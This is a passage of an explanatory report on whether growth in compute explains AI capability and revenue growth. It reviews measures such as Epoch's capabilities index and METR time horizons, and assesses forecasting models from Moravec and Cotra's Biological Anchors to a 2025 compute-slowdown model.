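# Does compute growth explain AI progress? Testing compute-extrapolation models against data on capability, compute and revenue

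## What is measured: compute, capability and revenue

Compute is the processing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The amount available has grown exponentially for more than a decade. AI systems have become far more capable over the same years, and recently the revenue of the companies that sell them has also grown exponentially. Does the growth in compute explain the growth in capability and revenue?

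Compute-extrapolation models are forecasting models that assume that compute growth explains AI progress. They project AI capability from the growth of available computation, usually adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, and sometimes project revenue as a further step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists these "compute-centric" models among the main ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The models' central estimates for AGI fall in the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey the review covers has a median of 2047 for a similar milestone.

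The case for extrapolation starts from four stylised facts, which are broad regularities, stated without their exceptions, that a model should explain. Around 2010, as the deep-learning boom began, AI researchers saw that AI capabilities were growing quickly. By about 2015 they could see that effective compute, which is computation adjusted for gains in efficiency, was also growing quickly. Around 2020 a stronger claim gained acceptance, that growth in effective compute directly unlocks more generally capable systems. More recent data show a fourth regularity, exponential growth in AI revenue.

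The 2020 claim differs from the ones around it because the word "unlocks" asserts a cause. A chart can show growth in compute, capability or revenue, but quantities that all rise steadily will correlate whether or not one causes the others to rise. Testing the claim requires measuring each quantity separately, and the quality of those measurements varies considerably.

### Training compute and the stock of chips

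Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train an AI model. If the developer has disclosed the size of the model and of its training data, analysts use a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Otherwise, analysts multiply the number of chips by the theoretical speed of each chip, the running time and the share of that speed that the run probably achieved. The developers of the leading models now seldom publish either set of inputs, so recent figures are mostly outsiders' estimates.

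Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a database of AI models. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Epoch found that training compute grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, and closer to fivefold a year after 2020.

The total stock of AI compute is the combined capacity of all the AI chips in the world. Analysts estimate it largely from chip sales and express it as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. Longterm Wiki gives Epoch AI's count as more than 15 million H100 equivalents. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of global capacity at seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Only part of this stock trains new models. Some of it serves customers, and some provides experiment compute, which developers use for research runs before and around the final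 training run. Training compute can grow faster than the stock for some years if developers give their largest runs a growing share of the chips, but not indefinitely.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Capability is harder to quantify. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. No single benchmark covers the range of capability from the models of 2023 to those of 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses the same method, with a different scaling, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

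Suppose that model A has taken only an easy benchmark, model C only a hard one, and model B both. B's two results indicate how much harder the hard benchmark is, and with that information one can place A and C on a common scale. Ho and colleagues do this for everything at once. They assign each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and they assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

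where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Far below that point its score sits near zero and far above it near 100%, and the slope determines how wide the informative band in between is. A least-squares fit then finds the values that best reproduce the data, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The researchers dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

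The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the index can be used to test compute-extrapolation models. A capability score inferred from compute could not show that compute matters. The capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time, which is more interesting because nothing in the method required it.

The fit determines only relative positions, so Epoch has to choose a zero and a unit. According to Globaia, a site that republishes the data, Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 160 is not "7% better" than 150. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move older scores by a few points.

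Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier, the best score at each date, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Its earlier estimate, in the December 2025 edition of its dashboard *Machine Learning Trends*, was 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Individual scores are less certain than the trend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals more than five months of progress at the current pace. Epoch AI also advises caution about results for models from before 2023.

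One number cannot describe a model completely. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models scored above the fit's predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several scored below them on GeoBench, which involves images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounted for about 81% of the variation, so there does seem to be something general to measure. The index is less reliable at the top of the scale. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the scores sit on the flat part of the S-curve and provide little information about how hard the benchmark is. The researchers suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The index is also built from benchmarks that are more artificial than real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual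 tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

Developers keep versions of the index that include models they have not released. Anthropic's version, the AECI, has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). OpenAI's version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check either series.

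### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR uses well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it uses expert estimates instead. An AI agent, which is a model with tools and a program that lets it act in steps, then tries every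 task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

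A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than humans. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

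The human times also come from people with as little context as a new hire or a freelancer, so METR thinks they probably overstate how long an expert who already knows the project would need. The tasks are tidy, too. METR scores "messiness" on a 16-point scale, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the longer tasks in the original study averaged 3.2 and never exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at very different levels. A horizon therefore applies to one family of tasks, and the trend probably generalizes to other work better than the number of hours does.

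The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 of the original 33 models on a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in the suite, the task length at which its fitted success rate would fall to 50% lies at or beyond the edge of the data, so small changes in a few results can shift the estimate a lot. A measurement above 16 hours on that suite is best treated as a lower bound.

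METR replaced the suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence on public models that is relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from the technology publication The Information: the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR extended the range partly by estimating how long people would need, which is cheaper than paying someone for several weeks of work but less reliable.

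The update also included tasks without a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. No comparable series exists yet for this kind of work, so its rate of improvement is unknown.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

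Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. It rises as methods and data improve. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year.

Ho and colleagues write a model's capability as C = k ln F + b, where F is its training compute, k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Leading developers improved their methods while they enlarged their training runs, so the two effects are hard to separate. To isolate k, the researchers compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of a family differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. They used this value to calculate b for every model and found that, among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a given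 capability therefore needed about a sixth of the compute it had needed the year before, since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

The range around that central figure is very wide. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold gain each year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, but the data were too sparse to test this.

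Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Across the full range of efficiency estimates, it could grow anywhere from fivefold to 250-fold. Some writers instead multiply efficiency by the world's stock of chips, which gives a slower central rate of about twentyfold. Effective compute is the most important variable in compute-extrapolation models, but also the least well measured. Because its efficiency component is derived from capability scores, it is not fully independent evidence about what causes capability.

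### Revenue and run rate

Revenue is commonly measured by the run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year, typically one month's sales times twelve. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is well above actual revenue over the past year. If monthly sales tripled at a steady pace over the past twelve months, revenue over those months is only about 60% of the final run rate.

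Run rates are popular because they are current, while annual accounts lag badly in a market that changes within months. But the figures often come from company statements or unnamed insiders, one unusual month distorts them, and companies differ in whether they count the share of sales that goes to their cloud partners. Revenue's advantage over the capability measures is that its unit, the dollar, stays the same throughout the series.

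### The growth rates side by side

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source | Uncertainty or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.4× | 2010–2024 | Epoch, via Longterm Wiki | Recent models mostly undisclosed |
| Training compute | about 5× | after 2020 | Epoch, via Longterm Wiki | As above |
| World stock of AI compute | about 3.3× (doubling in 7 months) | published January 2026 | Epoch AI | Includes chips that serve users |
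| Algorithmic efficiency | about 6× | models to 2025 | Ho and colleagues | 1× to 50× |
| ECI, best model | +14 points | September 2024 to mid-2026 | Epoch AI | 13 to 18 on the earlier estimate of 15.5 |
| 50% time horizon | about 3.3× (doubling in 7 months) | 2019 to early 2025 | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | Software and research tasks only |
| Time horizon, new suite | about 10× (doubling in 3.6 months) | published November 2026 | METR, via Faisal | Some human times are estimates |

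The annual multiples for the stock of compute and the time horizons are converted from the doubling times. The long series for training compute stops in 2024, while the capability series run well into 2026. Comparing the recent rise in capability with a fivefold growth in training compute therefore assumes that developers kept up that pace after the public figures became sparser.

### Why the scale matters

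In the table, compute and time horizons grow by a multiple each year, while the ECI rises by a number of points. Whether capability has grown "exponentially" depends on whether it is measured by time horizons or by the ECI, and the two measures are compatible.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If a model with 150 points has a horizon of one hour, a model with 155 points would have a horizon of two hours, one with 160 points four hours, and one with 165 points eight hours. Steady growth in the index therefore appears as a straight line on a chart of ECI points but as a steepening curve on a chart of hours. In a year with a 14-point gain, the horizon would double 2.8 times, or grow about sevenfold.

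Ho and colleagues found nearly the same conversion for the 50% horizon. They fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models and keeping the rest to check the result. The match was close (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). In ECI points, their line implies that the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points. Such conversions are useful for estimating horizons that METR has not measured directly, but they are based on models within the range that METR could measure. Naam mentions a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that uses Anthropic's AECI to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best models. That estimate extrapolates beyond the data used to fit the relationship.

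The choice of scale also affects what a compute-extrapolation model has to explain. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of compute. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the capability score rises by a constant number of points, and each point multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor. Exponential growth in compute is therefore enough to produce linear growth in the capability score and exponential growth in the time horizon.

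Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that neither chart has a proper vertical axis. Each extra degree on a thermometer is the same amount of extra heat, but no measure of AI capability has equal steps like this. Lewis argues that a small step on a benchmark may reflect a large step in real ability, or the reverse. A higher score is still evidence of a better model, so the order of the models still holds. Claims about the speed of progress are less secure, because a trend that is straight on one scale can accelerate or flatten on another that ranks every model the same way. The objection applies less to the time horizon, whose unit has a meaning outside the test, but an extra hour of task length may not be worth the same at two hours as at forty.

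## The case for extrapolating from compute

Forecasters were extrapolating from compute decades before anyone could measure AI capability on a common scale. The original argument used the human brain as a threshold. Its proponents estimated how much computing the brain does, worked out when machines would match it at an affordable price, and expected human-level AI at about that time. Later forecasters kept the projection but changed the threshold. The most recent version of the argument relies mainly on trends from the past decade.

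### Matching the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, was the first to date human-level AI in this way, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina because researchers understood it better than other parts of the brain and because robot-vision programs already did similar work. He repeated the calculation with newer figures in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one signals an edge or a movement in a small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or one billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

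The date then depends on the price of computing. Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people are plentiful, so the first machine to match the brain would change little. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their hardware cost about $1,000. In 1988 he estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹³ operations per second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 1998 he raised the estimate tenfold and still expected affordable machines in the 2020s.

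Moravec also had evidence that AI improves as researchers get faster machines. A computer that ran 1 million instructions per second could track a white line, and one a hundred times faster could follow a road. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 million instructions per second. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples came after computers passed 100 million.

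The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge cited Moravec's estimate in a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people and the future becomes impossible to foresee. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the argument. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching the brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023.

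Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain is 200 times Moravec's from 1998, yet both men arrived at dates in the 2020s. Exponential growth makes the date insensitive to errors in the estimate. If computing power per dollar doubles every 12 months, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years. A very rough estimate can therefore give a useful date, provided that it is an estimate of the right quantity.

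### From running a brain to training one

By 2020 a Japanese supercomputer could perform 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (FLOP/s), but no human-level AI existed, so hardware parity was clearly not enough. Modern AI systems need far more computation to train than to run, so Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, changed the threshold to the total computation needed for training. Her 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

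The 2022 review *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* describes Cotra's method. Cotra started from an estimate that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. She took a middle value of 10¹⁵ and multiplied it by ten because she judged artificial systems to be less efficient than natural ones. At about ten operations per parameter, a network of that size has 10¹⁵ parameters, compared with 10¹¹ for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. She then used scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs, to estimate how much compute it would take to train this network. That amount depends on how long the AI has to wait to find out whether it did well, which is longer when learning to run a company than when learning to play a slot machine.

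She also considered three other routes to a number, and gave each of the six a weight.

| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Computation by one brain from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Computation by all animals over evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
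| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights in the review add up to 90%. The lifetime figure is the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds of childhood and adolescence. The evolution figure is 10¹⁶ seconds multiplied by 10²⁰ living animals and 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal, as if every animal were a tiny worm.

At 2020 prices, 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make training affordable. Better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of national GDP. She estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

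*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that the report should not reduce anyone's uncertainty by much, because Cotra's distribution for the required compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. The forecast was still fairly stable when the review's author changed the weights, the spending ceiling and several growth rates together, which moved the median from 2052 to about 2065. However, such tests can only show stability across the values people try.

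In 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for the help that AI systems give to AI research. This moved the median from 2053, in his version of Cotra's forecast, to 2043.

The same year, Epoch AI published a forecast based on its Direct Approach, which replaces the biological anchors with a scaling law for language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the model's average error when it predicts text, and E is the part of that error that scaling cannot remove. As L approaches E, the model's writing becomes harder to distinguish from the human writing it learned from. Epoch AI asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell the two apart reliably. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, the model can probably produce work as good as a scientist's, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to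 train such a model.

This requirement is a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way that needs less compute than imitating human text, so Epoch AI shifted its distribution towards lower values. Combined with its projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, this gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI presented this as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its researchers' overall view. It polled its own staff to set the two most subjective inputs, the length of text and the slowness of human judges.

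### What the forecasts got wrong

The three models with medians of 2052, 2043 and 2029 each compare growing effective compute with a fixed requirement. The medians differ partly because the requirements differ and partly because forecasters disagreed about how fast effective compute would grow. We now have data to check the growth forecasts.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) goes through the errors, using a 2025 assessment of Davidson's model by John Crox. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how quickly the price of computation would fall. They ignored the growing length of training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to improve efficiency by about 30% a year. In Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, the improvement was about 200% a year, or a factor of 3.0. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective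 compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

Over five years, 30% annual progress makes training 3.7 times as efficient, while 200% makes it 243 times as efficient. The error in this one input therefore put the forecast off by a factor of about 65. The factor would be even larger with the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or by half about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than on general intelligence. Later research found that efficiency improves up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet had become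 easy compared with improving the best AI models. But Cotra's adjustment explains only part of the error, since even halving every 16 months means efficiency grows only about 68% a year. She had warned in her report that algorithmic progress was the component she had spent the least time on.

The corrected figure is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could move them by close to a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from better training data, or from a few methods that save more compute in larger runs. If it comes from those methods, part of what the retrospective counts as algorithmic progress depends on compute growth.

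The retrospective also describes Cotra's date as about twenty years too late. This claim is weaker than the one about her inputs because nobody has observed AGI arrive, so 2052 can only be compared with other forecasts. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, but the expert median of 2047 in the RAND review is still close to her original date. The data show that effective compute grew faster than she expected, but not how much of it AGI requires.

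### The argument from current trends

Today many supporters of compute extrapolation rely less on comparisons with the brain and more on measured growth. In their model, research and rising demand make effective compute grow exponentially, which drives exponential growth in capability and, through it, in revenue. The stylised facts fit this model. The simplest forecast is then that capability and revenue will keep growing at this pace until AI reaches human level. Supporters argue that anyone who expects an earlier slowdown needs a separate reason for it.

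Extrapolating from compute has a good precedent in Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip, which outlasted the technologies behind it. Moravec recounts that experienced engineers warned in the mid-1970s that chips were close to their physical limits, and that progress then sped up. AI progress has also continued through a change in method. METR's time horizons grew at first because developers trained larger models. More recently they have grown at least as fast through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for good answers.

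Still, the forecasters' own models include reasons to expect a slowdown. Training budgets cannot grow faster than the economy forever, so Cotra capped them at 1% of GDP. Epoch AI's cap for a single training run ranged from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output (about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level). Its model also limits the total gain from better algorithms. Neither limit is tied to human-level intelligence, so growth could slow before or after AI reaches it. A forecast of continued growth therefore also needs a reason to expect that AI will reach human level before spending and efficiency hit their limits.

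The fit with current trends is also a weak test of the threshold model, because the model would fit many other trends too. It predicts that AI has little impact long before machines match the brain and an enormous impact long afterwards, but it doesn't specify how the impact grows in between. Yudkowsky expected a sudden transition and the economist Robin Hanson a gradual one, and for years no data could settle their dispute. Exponential revenue growth in the 2020s is consistent with the model, but so are ten flat years followed by a jump.

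Defenders reply that the timing was a risky prediction. AI systems could do very little when Moravec and Vinge made their forecasts for the early decades of this century. Computers then reached a plausible estimate of the brain's power, and systems that could converse and write code appeared soon afterwards. Someone who thought compute was unimportant would have had no reason to expect these two events to happen so close together.

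This is better evidence than the shape of the revenue curve, although the prediction was less precise than it sounds. Estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000, which is about 13 years of progress at one doubling a year. The fastest supercomputers passed Moravec's 1988 figure in 2008, long before the current systems. Yudkowsky treats 2010 as Moravec's date for strong AI, but commenters on his post quote a heading from Moravec's book, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. The later date fits Moravec's argument about affordability better. On that reading, his forecast has not failed, but it has not come true yet either, because he was predicting machines that match people in every area.

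### Yudkowsky's objection and Shulman's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, he says that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. He argues that forecasters can measure only the first, and that they cannot work out the date without the other two.

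Yudkowsky thinks the brain's computing power doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, because AI uses computation so differently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks comparing operations per second is just as uninformative, and only seems more reasonable because people know less about how brains and future AI systems use those operations.

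Yudkowsky also tests Cotra's assumption about algorithms against the past. If better algorithms halve the compute a task requires every two to three years, researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that reached that level a decade later. Yudkowsky finds this absurd because new methods can do things that old ones could not do with any realistic amount of compute. He argues that assuming a steady fall in the compute a fixed method needs therefore misses most of the progress. He adds that forecasts of this type tend to put AGI about thirty years away whenever someone makes them, as Cotra's did.

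Events since then have partly supported Yudkowsky. Cotra's largest error was in estimating algorithmic progress, and it was in the direction he expected, since growing knowledge lowers the compute requirement. But spending and hardware prices, which he conceded could be graphed, followed Cotra's projections fairly closely, and much of the improvement in AI after 2020 came from larger training runs. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the dialogue that systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 surprised him by how far they got without special engineering for each field.

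The researcher Carl Shulman answered him in the comments on the post. Shulman agreed that progress depends on compute, human research and time, and said he would put all three in a model. But he argued that compute is the largest source of change and deserves the most attention, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour devoted to AI has grown by only a few. More compute also improves software indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with her report, added that a critic of compute forecasts should name a method with a better record. He thought these forecasts had done relatively well compared with the alternatives.

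Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, objected that algorithms improve even when research labour stays constant, because the same number of researchers will keep finding new methods each year. Slow growth in labour is therefore compatible with rapid growth in knowledge. She asked whether a traditional search program could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute. Mark Xu suggested in reply that each algorithm improves with compute only up to a point. Better algorithms raise that point, so more compute keeps improving results as long as researchers keep finding new ones.

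Christiano compared old and new chess programs to measure the contributions of hardware and software. Modern software would have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware therefore looks much more important for matching the 1995 champion. Software looks more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old programs could not reach that level even with much more computing power. The relative importance of compute and algorithms thus depends on the level of performance used for the comparison, which is also why progress on AlexNet was such a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

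## The compute model in equations, with a worked example

Compute and algorithms are also hard to compare because, as Shulman pointed out, compute helps researchers improve algorithms. If compute for experiments is the main limit on research, a company that slows its chip purchases also slows its algorithmic progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a small model on this idea to estimate how much later AI would reach various time horizons if compute growth slowed.

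### The equations

One equation turns effective compute into a time horizon:

Y = F(AC)

Y is METR's 50% time horizon in minutes, C is training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so AC is effective compute. Ho and colleagues used C for capability instead. The function F maps effective compute to the horizon, and the researchers assume only that it is smooth.

A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

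dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency rises, E is experiment compute, and λ and β are positive constants. The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more. A larger β means that improvements become harder to find more quickly as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

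growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If a company holds E fixed, A keeps rising, the denominator grows and the growth rate falls towards zero. Efficiency can grow at a steady percentage rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β. Writing g for a growth rate (the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm), this condition is

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

In steady growth, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how fast experiment compute grows. If A grows faster than this steady rate, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, which slows A's growth. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that at recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap between A's growth rate and the steady rate closes within months, so they ignore the transition to steady growth.

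Now let γ be the elasticity of the horizon to effective compute, so that 1% more effective compute makes the horizon γ% longer. The horizon then grows at the rate γ(g_C + g_A). If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the same rate g as total research and development (R&D) compute, substituting for g_A gives

g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × g

The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of more experiments. If γ and λ/β are constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore double the horizon's doubling time.

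The researchers leave λ and β as symbols in their main argument because the forecast needs only the combined multiplier. In an appendix they use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the indirect effect almost as large as the direct one. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute every year, its training runs would grow fourfold and its algorithms would become about 3.7 times as efficient each year.

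Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Within the model, this is possible only if γ stayed constant, which means F must be a power law, Y = k(AC)^γ, where k is a constant. This argument assumes the rest of the model is correct, so the researchers also looked for evidence on γ that didn't come from trends over time.

### OpenAI's record and two model families

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI for the historical trend because it was the company with the most available data on both R&D compute and time horizons. They estimated its spending on R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 from its nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's data, leaving out the compute used to serve customers. To convert dollars to FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. They took the time horizons from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software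 Tasks*.

On a logarithmic chart, both series are close to straight lines with nearly the same slope, so the multiplier γ(1 + λ/β) is close to 1. The appendix gives a γ of 0.454, which with a λ/β of 0.95 makes the multiplier 0.89, reasonably close to 1. At this γ, doubling effective compute makes the horizon about 1.37 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

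The estimate of γ comes from comparisons within two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, A stays nearly fixed while C varies. Ho and colleagues make similar within-family comparisons. If F is a power law, each family should form a straight line on log-log axes, and the two lines should have the same slope.

The researchers fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, but the lines levelled off among the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models grew. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error, and the slope then explained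 95% of the remaining variation.

The researchers measured horizons directly on METR's task suite only for Llama, and did so less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains this method. When only an overall score is available, the method assumes that the model's success rate falls with task length at a typical pace, then finds the horizon that would produce the observed score. METR warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. These errors are most likely for the smallest and largest models in a family, which are also the ones that show whether the line bends. Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

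They also used γ to estimate that algorithmic efficiency had grown about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

### The forecast under a compute slowdown

For future compute, the researchers used OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute follows its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect such a slowdown, arguing that larger investments take longer to build.

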